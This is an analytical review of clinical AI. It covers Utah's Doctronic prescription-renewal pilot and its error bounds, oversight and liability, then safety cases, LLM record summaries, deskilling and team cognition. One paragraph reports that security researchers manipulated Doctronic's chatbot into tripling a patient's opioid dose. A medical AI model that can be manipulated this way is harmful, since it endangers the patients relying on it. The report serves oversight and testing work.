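The bounds for Doctronic are also too low. The most dangerous mistake is wrongly renewing a drug, which the AI can't do when it escalates a case, so the bounds should count only the renewals it recommends. At the rate of the first five months, 250 patients with one request each would produce 180 recommended renewals, and the bound would be 1.7%.

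Mixing drugs weakens the evidence further, because the agreement counts patients in total rather than per drug. With 190 drugs on the list, 250 patients making one request each would average little more than one per drug. If 12 of them took a blood thinner and all 12 renewals were sound, the error rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 22%. (The 3/n shortcut, which is less accurate for small numbers, gives 25%.) Renewals of cholesterol tablets provide a little evidence about blood thinners, since the same software conducts every interview, but the dangerous omissions differ from drug to drug. Nolla's 100 patients all have acne, which has only a few possible treatments, so they may provide the state with more evidence about that condition than Doctronic's 250 provide about any single drug.

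The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every serious error. If they recognise only a fraction d of them, the bound becomes 3/(n × d). If d is one half, 250 clean cases give a bound of 2.4%. For errors caused by facts missing from the interview, d may be close to zero, and then even 3,000 clean reviews would provide almost no evidence that such errors are rare. To detect them, someone has to check the patient's full record or find out later what happened to the patient.

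Reviewing ordinary cases doesn't test for deliberate misuse either. PYMNTS describes security researchers who got Doctronic's system to triple a patient's opioid dose. The renewal pilot excludes controlled substances, including opioids, and the state's page mentions hard stops to keep the AI from dispensing them. Testers have to look for such weaknesses on purpose, because few of the first 250 patients are likely to try to trick the chatbot.

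Fierce Healthcare describes the company as checking 10% of cases in phase two, whereas the agreement requires it to check all of them. This matters because, for 1,000 patients, 100 reviews that found no errors would support an upper bound of 3% on the error rate, compared with 0.3% if all 1,000 were reviewed.

Random sampling in phase three would be slow to reveal a rare fault. Suppose the AI handles 1,000 renewals a month and makes a serious error in one of them. Reviewers who check 5% to 10% at random would find such an error about once every 10 to 20 months. They would find more if they also checked cases that are more likely to contain mistakes, such as patients on blood thinners or those who later went to hospital. Changes to the software also weaken the earlier evidence. If Doctronic makes the AI less cautious, the results from the first 250 patients will come from a version that is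 no longer in use.

### The dispute over missing records

On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot. They had learned about it only after it started. They also disagreed that renewals are routine. They argued that a prescriber should check each time whether the dose is still right, whether side effects or interactions have appeared, and whether the drug still works. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, supported the board for similar reasons.

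The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that a physician was still approving every renewal and that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. This is a good reason not to suspend phase one, but it doesn't answer the objection to phases two and three.

The May memo deals with the harder problem, which is that the AI sees pharmacy records but usually not the patient's medical record. Pharmacy records contain the drugs a patient has collected. They normally lack blood tests, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and hospital letters, any of which might be a reason to stop a drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered three options:

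- Require the full record, or else a free video visit with a Doctronic clinician.
- Recommend the record or the free visit, and note the patient's reason for declining.
- Change nothing.

It chose the second. Its best argument is that ordinary renewals are often less careful than the board's letter suggests. A covering doctor may approve a queue of requests with little individual review, telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients they have never met, and Utah pharmacists can give an emergency 30-day supply without any prescriber. The memo also admits that these comparisons are weak, because a pharmacist may know the patient, an emergency doctor can examine them, and past records matter most in long-term treatment. It says there is little precise national data on how carefully clinicians review renewals, so nobody knows whether the AI is replacing good checks or poor ones.

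The memo also argues, less convincingly, that the drug list already excludes the medicines for which full records matter most. But the list in the agreement includes metformin, lisinopril and atorvastatin, and the memo itself says that kidney tests are relevant to metformin and some blood pressure drugs, and liver tests to statins such as atorvastatin. It also proposes a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal of chlorthalidone, another blood pressure drug on the list.

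The argument from access is stronger. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, by one estimate in the memo, and some patients wait weeks or months for a first appointment. Running out of blood pressure tablets during that wait may harm a patient more than renewing them without a recent blood test. However, under the strict option, people without a doctor could have used the free video visit. The option would have excluded only those who refused the visit or couldn't manage it, and the state didn't estimate how many people that would be.

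The memo links missed medication to about 125,000 deaths and $100 billion to $300 billion in spending each year across the United States, but these national totals are of little use in judging this pilot. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription, though that category includes patients who can't afford the drug. A quick renewal doesn't help them, or people who stop taking tablets because of side effects. At three months the state had no robust evidence of benefit. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) also mentions a possible drawback of convenient renewals, since doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for other checks.

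The early results were less convincing because the reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic, which needs good results to reach the later phases. They queried 9% of renewals, so they were not approving everything, but automation bias may have increased their agreement if they saw the AI's recommendation before forming a view. Stanford Law School noted in March that there were no plans for an independent evaluation, but the state has since begun one. In October it announced further pilots and outside evaluators, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026). *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reported the same month that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had joined the experiment. If evaluators could compare the AI's decisions with patients' records at such hospitals, they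 could look for the omissions that Doctronic's reviewers could not see.

The history of the drug list shows why it matters who decides that a task is low-risk. Doctronic proposed the list and described renewals as lower-risk encounters. Utah clinicians then reviewed it and had several drugs removed, but the list attached to the agreement still included flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats and can also cause dangerous ones. The state proposed removing it only after members of the medical and pharmacy boards objected. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that a drug for irregular heartbeats has since been removed, and that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme is a doctor. It would be better for doctors without a stake in the product to classify each drug separately before the launch, because "prescription renewal"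 is too broad a category to call safe or unsafe.

### Who answers for a mistake

The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy agreed to suspend part of that responsibility. The state's licensing division will not pursue Doctronic for practising without a licence when its AI renews a drug under the agreement. Nor will it discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on such a renewal, if the physician relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient. This partly protects the physician from becoming a "liability sink", at least before the licensing authorities.

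Under the agreement, anyone harmed by the AI keeps their legal remedies, including the right to sue, and Doctronic must cover any resulting claims against the two state offices. But the company's terms of service said that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its May memo, the state proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). However, the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello told Marketplace that courts have not yet settled whether the company behind an AI bears a doctor's responsibility. The first injured patient may therefore have to pay for a lawsuit to resolve that question.

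Federal law is just as unsettled. The FDA told the Associated Press that it had not authorised any AI chatbot, and The Philadelphia Inquirer describes the agency's approach as hands-off. Doctronic regards its AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Bressman (2026) argues in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* that the AI meets the FDA's definition of a medical device. He appears to be right about the later phases, because the exemption for decision support applies to software that advises a professional who can review the advice, and no professional does so when the AI renews a prescription without a clinician. Utah cannot waive federal law, and its agreement with Doctronic makes the company responsible for obtaining any federal permission it needs.

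Bressman would prefer to license AI somewhat like a doctor, with common national standards, tests of competence before use and monitoring afterwards. Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have proposed state licences. A licence would suit an LLM with many uses better than single-use approval does. But each task would still need its own evidence, because a model that handles contraceptives well may handle blood thinners badly.

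The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI, which includes AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment. Under Article 14, makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Oversight must fit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, but the Act does not require a clinician to approve each decision. By contrast, it generally requires two people to confirm a match made by a system that identifies people remotely, for instance by their faces.

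Sampling, escalation and an effective way to stop the system might therefore satisfy Article 14 for a very low-risk task. A hospital would still have to show that its overseers could notice a problem and act on it. The Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2027 for these duties for medical devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to as late as 2 August 2028.

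### Scope of practice and safety case

A doctor's scope of practice is what the doctor is allowed to do. Liu and Liu adapt the idea to software with an "automation scope of practice", a record of which actions an AI may take and under what conditions. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* adds triggers for closer review, including severe or irreversible harm, conflicting information, and a risk of treating some patient groups unfairly. High-stakes tasks with hard-to-check answers go in a tier that a hospital may not delegate to AI at all.

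Utah's proposals for the blood thinner apixaban come close to such a record, although the state doesn't use the term:

| Part of the record | Rule for apixaban |
|---|---|
| Permitted action | Renew an existing prescription, at first for 30 days |
| Questions before each renewal | Bleeding, signs of bleeding in the brain, new aspirin or similar painkillers, recent or planned procedures |
| Required information | Current laboratory results |
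| Escalation | Any "yes" goes to a physician |
| Regular review | Physician visit at about 90 days, then a physician's review twice a year |

These rules are much better than a general instruction to escalate complex cases, because a reviewer can check whether the software followed each one. They also show how much human work remains in a supposedly automatic renewal. For apixaban, the AI would mostly handle renewals in the months between physician reviews.

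A scope of practice sets out an AI's permissions, but the hospital also needs reason to believe they are safe. Engineers in other industries give such reasons in a safety case. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, a 2020 paper on accountability and safety, describes a safety case as a reasoned argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a defined use in a defined environment. The "autonomy safety case" proposed by Liu and Liu ties each permission to evidence from the place where the AI will work and lists the remaining risks. If the supporting conditions fail, the hospital withholds, reduces or suspends the permission.

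The central claim of a safety case for apixaban might be that fewer than one renewal in 1,000 leads to a serious bleed that a physician's review would have prevented. Agreement between the AI and Doctronic's physicians would be weak evidence for this. Following up about 3,000 apixaban renewals and finding no such bleed would be much stronger evidence, but could take years. Until then, the safety case would have to rely on the required blood tests, the physician visits and the evidence from similar drugs, and include the caveat that patients may not recognise the signs of internal bleeding.

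A safety case can also go out of date even if the software doesn't change. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* argues that a hospital should keep checking whether delegation still suits the individual patient. Someone who was a good candidate for automatic renewal in January may have kidney disease by June. The paper recommends that the safety case specify when the AI's authority shrinks or ends, who is responsible for unfinished tasks, and how quickly a reviewer must respond.

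Developers usually write the safety case and benefit if it succeeds, so, like the early Doctronic results, it needs a critical reader from outside the company. The approach is untested for clinical AI of this kind, and a hospital could produce a long document that nobody uses. An early test would be whether the document sets a limit, such as an error rate or a number of missed escalations, at which the AI has to stop.

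## AI as an extension of the clinician's thinking

In cognitive extension, AI supports a doctor's thinking but leaves the decisions to the doctor. For example, software might condense ten years of a patient's notes into one page, which the doctor reads before deciding what to do. An auditor therefore has no AI decision to compare with a physician's, as there would be if AI renewed a prescription by itself. Hadweh and colleagues call cognitive extension perhaps the most promising of the four roles, and describe the work it leaves to people, such as complex reasoning and ethical judgement, as "uniquely human" strengths.

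That description already looks out of date for complex reasoning, because AI systems have outscored physicians on difficult simulated cases. A better argument for dividing the work this way is that the clinician can see and question the patient and is accountable for the decision.

Cognitive extension gives the clinician an organised picture of the case, such as a timeline of drugs or every letter about the same symptom, whereas decision support gives a verdict, such as "probable sepsis". Sokol and colleagues describe two patients whose readings are identical at one moment, although one is recovering and the other is getting worse. A model given only those readings makes the same prediction for both. A chart of the past two days would show the doctor the difference at a glance.

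Writers don't always distinguish AI that extends a clinician's thinking from AI that returns a verdict. *The augmented physician* (Bouabida, Chaves and Anane, 2026) defends AI as a cognitive extension but includes risk-prediction models, which return verdicts. Its main argument is the growth of medical literature, whose doubling time it estimates at 50 years in 1950 and 3.5 years in 2010. It concedes that most of this growth is at the margins of medicine and that the basic treatment of common conditions changes slowly. The limits of working memory are a stronger argument. Sánchez puts its capacity at about four chunks of information, so no doctor can hold 300 clinic notes in mind, however much medicine they know.

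### Otto's notebook

The idea that a tool can be part of someone's thinking owes much to *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998), which argues that if we would call a process thinking when it happens inside the head, we should also call it thinking when it happens outside. One example is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape in the mind takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while turning it on the screen takes about 300, including the time to select the button. Players often turn a shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit, and Clark and Chalmers count the button press as part of the player's thinking.

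An LLM that rearranges a patient's notes helps the doctor see whether the findings fit together, much as rotating a Tetris piece helps a player see whether it fits. But unlike rotation, which leaves the piece's shape unchanged, an LLM can omit information from the record or add information that isn't in it.

In Clark and Chalmers's best-known example, Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he needs to remember in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, 53rd Street, and walks there. Inga remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she recalled it. They list four features that make the notebook part of his mind, though they regard the last as debatable. An LLM's summary of a patient's record has only some of these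 features.

| Condition | Otto's notebook | LLM summary of a record |
|---|---|---|
| Constant use | He rarely acts without consulting it | Met if the doctor opens it at every visit |
| Easy access | He carries it with him | Met for the summary, but the notes behind it are as hard to read as before |
| Ready trust | He automatically believes what he reads | Depends on the doctor, and probably grows as summaries turn out to be right |
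| Earlier endorsement | He accepted each fact when he wrote it down | Not met, because the software has just written the text, often from other people's notes |

This argument depends heavily on Otto readily trusting his notebook. If he checked every address against a map, the notebook would be more like a tourist's guidebook than a memory. But the same trust means he can act on an error without catching it. Clark and Chalmers imagine a Twin Otto who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake, and so walks there. His reasoning is as good as Otto's, so reasoning more carefully would not help him. A doctor with a faulty AI summary is in a worse position, because Twin Otto wrote the entry himself and could have noticed the mistake as he made it.

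The classical conditions for an extended mind include accepting a tool's output automatically. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that people who use an LLM well consult it and do not meet these conditions, since automatic acceptance is the main way human-AI teams fail. It instead uses the term "AI extenders", from Hernández-Orallo and Vold, for tools that add to a person's abilities without requiring automatic trust. Other philosophers doubt that a closely connected tool ever becomes part of the mind, and *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) describes the alternative view that it is only scaffolding. The dispute matters little for patients, because an unnoticed error misleads the doctor either way.

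Clark has since written about generative AI and, according to *Doom Researching* (2026), recommends "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning critical habits that keep outsourced thinking from damaging a person's own. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, describe a chatbot that answers questions by searching Clark's publications. They argue that it probably does not have an extended mind, partly because a separate app runs the search and gives it the results, whereas Otto opens the notebook himself. By that test, a doctor who searches a record to answer a question is more like Otto than one who receives a ready-made summary before the visit.

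A search can also miss a fact when the text is divided into long sections. When Smart and colleagues divided Clark's writings into paragraphs, the chatbot could answer a question about his cat, Lolo. With longer sections, the search missed every passage that mentioned her because the surrounding text obscured the detail. A search of patient records could miss an allergy in the same way if it appears only once in a long hospital letter.

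### One patient and three faulty summaries

Suppose a 64-year-old man sees a new doctor because he is tired and gets breathless on the stairs. He has a bowel cancer that is slowly bleeding. Two years ago, another doctor found that he was short of iron, prescribed tablets and booked a colonoscopy (a camera examination of the bowel), but the patient did not attend. He has also seen doctors several times about anxiety. An LLM condenses his 12 years of notes into one page. The summary could go wrong in three ways.

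It could omit the missed colonoscopy. The doctor would then read about an iron deficiency that somebody found and treated, and investigate the heart and lungs.

It could invent a fact by turning the booking into a result, "colonoscopy 2024: normal". Suppose the doctor would otherwise have put the chance of bowel cancer at 5%, and that colonoscopy finds 95% of such cancers and never raises a false alarm. Ignoring any cancer that started later, the chance after a normal result is

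(0.05 × 0.05) ÷ (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95) ≈ 0.3%

The doctor reasons correctly and stops worrying about the bowel. A doctor who carelessly ignored old test results would have served this patient better.

The summary could also be entirely true but open with "long-standing anxiety, repeated attendances" and mention the missed colonoscopy only in its last line. Sokol and colleagues name anchoring, or sticking to a first impression, as one of the two most common causes of poor diagnostic reasoning, and here the software would supply that impression. The doctor might ask about stress and run out of time before discussing the bowel.

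The doctor makes every decision in all three versions. Linking each statement to the original note would expose the invented result, because its link would lead to a booking. The links would not reveal the omission, because there is no statement to click on. In the third version, they would confirm that every statement is true.

Information processing therefore doesn't separate cleanly from judgement. To put the missed colonoscopy in the first line, the software has to treat bleeding as a possible cause of the tiredness, which is part of making the diagnosis. If the same man had come about his knee, a good summary would have started with something else. Some jobs do separate well, such as listing every current prescription or plotting every haemoglobin result, where a hospital can check that nothing is missing. The division of labour that Hadweh and colleagues propose suits those jobs, but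 becomes less clear the more choices the software has to make.

Software trained on doctors' consultations can learn the shortcuts they take when busy, along with their knowledge. This happened when Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, gave one version of a history-taking chatbot extra training on 515 recorded consultations from Chinese clinics. In tests on 300 simulated patients, that version skipped questions that guidelines recommend and failed to give a needed diagnosis in 30% of cases.

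### Accuracy, time and workload

In 2025, Asgari and colleagues measured inventions and omissions in notes that an LLM wrote from consultation transcripts. Clinicians checked 12,999 sentences in 450 notes and found that 1.47% contained something the transcript didn't support. The notes also left out relevant information from 3.45% of the transcript sentences. The clinicians rated 84 of the inventions and 286 of the omissions as major, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment. Most of the major errors were therefore omissions, which links can't reveal.

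A rate of 1.47% per sentence sounds low, but these notes averaged 29 sentences. If errors fell at random, the share of notes with at least one invention would be

1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁹ ≈ 35%

The true share is probably lower because errors tend to cluster. The figures also average over 18 set-ups of the software, some much better than others. But one consultation is far easier to condense than 12 years of records.

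Links to published evidence have a similar weakness. In 2025, Wu and colleagues tested whether the sources that LLMs cite support the models' medical statements, and found that about 30% of statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked that support. Newer models are probably more reliable, but citations protect patients only if someone opens the source and checks it against the statement.

The reported effects on workload are more encouraging. Bouabida and colleagues describe a study of 263 physicians who started using software that listens to the consultation and drafts the note. After 30 days, the share with burnout had fallen from 51.9% to 38.8%. The physicians also reported less mental workload and spending nearly an hour less per day writing notes outside working hours. But this was a before-and-after comparison over one month, and enthusiasm for a new tool may account for some of the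 improvement.

A randomised trial of 238 doctors by Lukac and colleagues, published in 2025, found smaller savings. One product reduced the time doctors spent on notes by 9.5% compared with the control group, and another made no clear difference. Doctors may still find the work less tiring even if it takes almost as long, since correcting a draft can be easier than writing from memory.

Bouabida and colleagues also say that the gains in efficiency do not seem to reduce safety, but the figures they give for this are savings of 30% to 40% in documentation time, which don't measure whether the notes are accurate. Accuracy matters beyond the visit because today's note is a source for next year's summary. If nobody corrects an invented allergy, a later summary will repeat it and link to the mistaken note, which will seem to confirm the allergy.

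### A chatbot before the consultation

Tao and colleagues tested a version of their chatbot without the extra training in a randomised trial at two hospitals in western China. They analysed data from 2,069 patients who saw 111 specialists between February and April 2025. One group used the chatbot alone before the appointment, another used it with help from staff, and a third did not use it. The chatbot asked about symptoms and medical history, then wrote a report for the specialist. Patients who used it alone did as well as those who had help.

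| Average time in minutes | Chatbot alone | No chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Patient talks to the chatbot | 3.51 | 0 |
| Specialist reads the report | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Consultation | 3.14 | 4.41 |
| Specialist's total | 3.39 | 4.48 |

Consultations were 28.7% shorter with the chatbot. Specialists saved about 24% of their time when the time they spent reading reports is included. Patients spent more time in total describing their problem, but more than half of that time was with the chatbot.

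Patients rated communication with their doctor as easier after using the chatbot (3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.44), though they knew which group they were in. Specialists gave the reports 3.69 for helping to coordinate care, compared with 1.73 for the control reports, but this comparison is of little use because the control reports contained only the patient's age and sex. The trial did not measure whether diagnoses were correct or whether patients recovered sooner.

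The study also tested more than cognitive extension, because the reports gave possible diagnoses, tests and treatments as well as the history. Of the 72 specialists who found the chatbot useful for decisions, 63 valued its suggested diagnoses and 56 valued its history-taking. If users value the diagnoses most, it may be hard to keep them out of a tool meant to organise information.

Tao and colleagues tested whether specialists simply adopted the chatbot's text. They trained a model to tell chatbot-group notes from control notes, using two-thirds of a set of 576 clinical notes from the two chatbot groups and 300 from the control group. On the remaining notes, the model had an F1 score of 0.57. F1 combines the share of chatbot-group notes the model finds with the share of its "chatbot" labels that are correct. Because about 66% of the notes came from the chatbot groups, labelling them by coin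 toss would also score about 0.57. The researchers call this "compelling evidence" that specialists did not directly adopt the chatbot's text.

That conclusion is too strong. To prevent copying, the researchers had specialists read the report on the patient's phone. In a hospital where the report appears inside the electronic record, copying takes two clicks. The test could also miss a specialist who adopted the chatbot's diagnosis but wrote it in their own words, which would matter more to the patient than copied sentences.

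The specialist's notes also had nothing to compare with the report in roughly 24% to 31% of cases, depending on the topic. In the rest, the notes and the report agreed more than 90% of the time. The trial can't show whether they agreed because both were right or because the specialist followed the chatbot. A better test would be to plant a harmless error in some simulated patients' reports and count how often it reached the notes.

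### Detection without AI in Polish colonoscopy clinics

Using a tool to reduce mental work is called cognitive offloading. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) point out that people usually welcome the lighter load but worry that their own abilities will suffer. The best-known medical evidence for this comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) on the screen during the examination. This software is a form of decision support, but the same worry applies to any tool that takes over part of a clinician's thinking.

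The software helps clinicians detect adenomas in more patients while it is switched on. Sánchez describes a trial of 685 patients in which it raised the share with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%, and another of 1,058 patients in which the share rose from 20.3% to 29.1%.

In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied what happened when the software was off. They compared records from the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced it at the end of 2021. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the introduction, the date of the examination determined whether the doctors used AI.

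| Period | AI | Patients | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| After | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors may have become used to waiting for the software to mark something and searched less actively without it.

But nobody randomised the doctors to work with or without AI over the whole period, and other things changed too. The number of colonoscopies rose by 74%, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The patients in the second period may also have had fewer adenomas. The last row of the table fits either explanation. If AI had added the 9 to 14 points seen in the trials to the original 28.4%, detection with AI would have been about 37% to 43%. Instead, it was lower than detection without AI a few months earlier.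 Lost skill could explain this only if it also affected examinations with AI or if the software helped much less than in the trials. It would be surprising for such experienced doctors to lose so much skill in three months.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may have lost a habit of attention that would return after a few weeks without the software. Researchers could check this by randomising doctors to work with or without AI for several months, testing them all without it, and testing them again later. Sánchez searched the literature up to August 2026 and cites only this one study of lost skill, treating it as a signal rather than proof. Sánchez did not aim to find every study, but there is not yet enough evidence to say how large the effect is or how long it lasts.

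### Skills never learned and skills worth giving up

A doctor who switches to summaries after 20 years of reading full records may get slower at reading records but still knows what a full one contains, while a trainee who has only ever read summaries may not know what is missing. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on cognitive effort and task performance*, the plan for an experiment with college students, describes the underlying concern that people who can skip a demanding task miss the practice that develops the ability. A before-and-after study like the Polish one can't detect this in trainees, because they have no earlier skill level to compare against. Researchers would have to compare trainees who learned with the tool to those who learned without it.

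How much practice a trainee loses depends on what they hand over to AI. *Doom Researching* distinguishes looking up a reference, having AI summarise material instead of reading it, and letting AI determine which questions matter. In a clinic, a trainee who has software fetch last month's potassium result loses almost no useful practice. They lose more if it summarises the record, and the most if it decides what to ask the patient.

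Losing a skill isn't always bad. Few people would want doctors to give up calculators to preserve their long division. Clark and Chalmers argue that abilities that depend on a tool can still count as real thinking, even if they aren't fully portable, as long as the tool is there when the person needs it. Brains also fail at times, for instance during sleep or drunkenness.

The colonoscopy figures show when such an exchange would be worthwhile. Suppose AI raises detection from 28.4% to 37.2%, the smaller of the two trial gains, while detection without AI falls to 22.4%. If AI is available for a share u of examinations, average detection is at least as good as before when

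37.2u + 22.4(1 − u) ≥ 28.4

This holds if u is at least 41%, so an occasional breakdown would hardly matter. But if detection with AI is only 25.3%, as in Poland, even software that never breaks down would leave patients worse off than before. The argument for giving up a skill therefore depends on both how often the tool works and how well doctors perform with it once they rely on it.

Checking a record summary for omissions takes the same skill that the summary replaces. A doctor can catch a calculator error with a rough estimate, but has no equally quick way to estimate what 300 notes contain. A hospital could have doctors read the full record of one patient in 20 before opening the summary, then list what the summary left out. If the full record takes 20 minutes to read and the summary two, this would add about one minute per patient on average. Doctors would keep practicing the skill,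 trainees would learn what a complete record looks like, and the hospital would have its own count of omissions.

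## How teams think together and whether AI can take part

Most hospital care depends on several people who each know part of a patient's case. If an AI summary leaves something out, the doctor reading it may still find out because a nurse remembers the patient or a pharmacist queries a drug. Psychologists disagree about whether a team's cognition lies in its members' heads or in their conversation, and the answer affects what an AI would have to do to take part.

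### Three accounts of team cognition

One account is that members of good teams have shared mental models, which are compatible understandings of the task and of each other's roles. Suppose an artery tears during an abdominal operation. The surgeon presses on it, the nurse already has a clamp ready and the anaesthetist sends for blood, without anyone giving instructions. If the anaesthetist had thought the bleeding was under control, the blood would have arrived late.

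Researchers measure a team's shared mental models by questioning its members separately and comparing their answers. *Team cognition in healthcare simulation* (Evans, Evans and Lingard, 2025) describes a study in which surgical staff sorted 20 tasks, such as inserting a urinary catheter, by when they should happen and who should do them. Researchers can then calculate how similar the answers are to each other and, because a team can agree on a bad plan, how close they are to an expert's.

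A second account, transactive memory, is about team members knowing who knows what. On a ward, the pharmacist knows how to adjust a dose for failing kidneys, and the night nurse knows that the patient was confused at 3 a.m. The doctor doesn't need to know either of these things in advance, but does need to know whom to ask and whether to believe the answer. Researchers usually measure transactive memory with questionnaires about the members' expertise and how much they rely on each other's knowledge. They can also watch a team at work and record who asks whom for information.

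In *Interactive team cognition* (2013), Cooke and colleagues argue that team cognition is an activity that takes place in the team's communication, that it is inseparable from its context, and that researchers should study it at the level of the whole team. During a resuscitation, for example, the leader asks for adrenaline, and the nurse repeats the dose, gives it and announces that it is in. If the nurse gives it silently, the leader may order it again, even if everyone knows the guidelines and who is in charge of drugs. Researchers measure this kind of cognition by recording messages and actions and analysing how the team's coordination changes over time.

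In healthcare studies, observers often rate the team after the exercise, but Evans and colleagues warn that such ratings may reflect how well the team performed more than what its members understood. A more direct method is to pause a simulation and ask each person privately who is leading or what equipment the team will need next. Two studies of healthcare teams reported no adverse effects from these interruptions.

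### Team cognition and performance

*The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010), the best-known summary of the evidence, pooled 65 studies covering 3,738 teams, none with an AI member in the modern sense. The correlation between team cognition and performance was 0.38 after correcting for imperfect measurement. If both follow a bell curve, about 62 of every 100 teams with above-average cognition would also perform above average, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated.

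Cohesion and teamwork behaviours, such as coordinating and monitoring progress, together explained 11.6% of the differences in performance between teams. Adding team cognition raised this to 18.4%.

| Correlation with performance | Shared mental models | Transactive memory |
|---|---|---|
| All teams | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Action teams, such as military crews | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Decision-making teams, such as managers setting a budget | 0.40 | 0.30 |
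| Project teams, such as engineers | 0.52 | 0.54 |

Surgical and resuscitation teams most resemble action teams, in which knowing who knows what was more strongly linked to performance than shared mental models were. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus had predicted that shared mental models would matter most in these teams. If the pattern holds in hospitals, it is encouraging for AI, because staff can learn what information a program can provide even if the program has no model of the team. But only four of the 65 studies measured both kinds of cognition, so the difference may come from the studies' tasks or methods.

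These are also correlations, and a team that has just done well may conclude that its members know each other's strengths. The correlation was stronger when people judged the performance (0.44) than when researchers used an objective measure such as a simulation score (0.31), which suggests that favourable impressions inflate the correlation somewhat.

A later meta-analysis, *Conditioning team cognition* (2023), found that team cognition matters most when a team has few other supports, such as good leadership, structure or technology. Staff who meet for the first time at a cardiac arrest can't rely on knowing each other, but they have a strict protocol, so it's hard to predict how much a hospital team would gain from better team cognition.

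### Ten challenges for an automated team member

*Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) is the classic list of what a machine would need to be part of a team. The paper starts from what people do when they work together. They enter a "Basic Compact", a usually unspoken agreement to pursue shared goals and to warn the others before dropping out. They are predictable, and they can redirect each other. They also maintain common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share, and repair it when they notice a misunderstanding.

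Klein and colleagues watched an army exercise in which an important event appeared on a shared display. The commander telephoned a staff member to make sure he had seen it, because the display could not show who had looked. An electronic patient record has the same weakness. A dangerous potassium result may be visible to everyone on the ward while each person assumes somebody else is dealing with it.

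The table lists the ten challenges. The last column is a judgement, not a test result, based on what LLMs can do in conversation and how GPT-4 behaved in the trial by Everett and colleagues.

| Challenge | What the AI would have to do | Do current LLM agents meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Basic Compact | Work towards the team's goals and warn others if it can't do its part | Partly: they accept a role readily but may skip a step without warning |
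| Adequate models | Work out what teammates intend and whether they are struggling | Partly, from what people write or say |
| Predictability | Act as teammates expect | Not reliably: the same case can produce different answers |
| Directability | Change course when told | Mostly, with lapses |
| Status and intentions | Show what it is doing and how close it is to its limits | Partly: they can describe a plan but may be confident and wrong |
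| Interpreting signals | Notice hesitation, haste or silence | Hardly, if they see only the record |
| Goal negotiation | Discuss goals and revise them | Mostly, though they may give way too easily |
| Collaboration | Treat plans as provisional and revise them with others | Mostly |
| Attention management | Alert people to what matters without flooding them | Depends on the design of the alerts |
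| Cost control | Keep the effort of coordination low | Partly: they are easy to instruct, but their work takes time to check |

LLM agents do best on the challenges they can meet by conversing well. Klein and colleagues thought future agents might work with people the way a young child or a novice does, taking language too literally and missing nuance. Their prediction about language is already out of date. It is still harder to make agents predictable and aware of their limits, which is what a clinician most needs from an AI that is usually right.

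A limit is easiest to state when somebody has already defined it. Ong and colleagues give the example of automatic landing systems, which pilots may not use above a certified maximum crosswind. They say it is still an open question whether generative AI can work within such clear boundaries. A hospital can set some limits outside the model, for instance by blocking the use of a dosing assistant for children, but it can't do this for weaknesses that nobody has found.

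Directability and predictability can conflict. Klein and colleagues point out that an agent that keeps adapting to its user becomes harder to predict. A nurse who knows that the software always lists drug allergies first can check them quickly. If the software learns to rearrange the page for each reader, the nurse has to look for the allergies every time.

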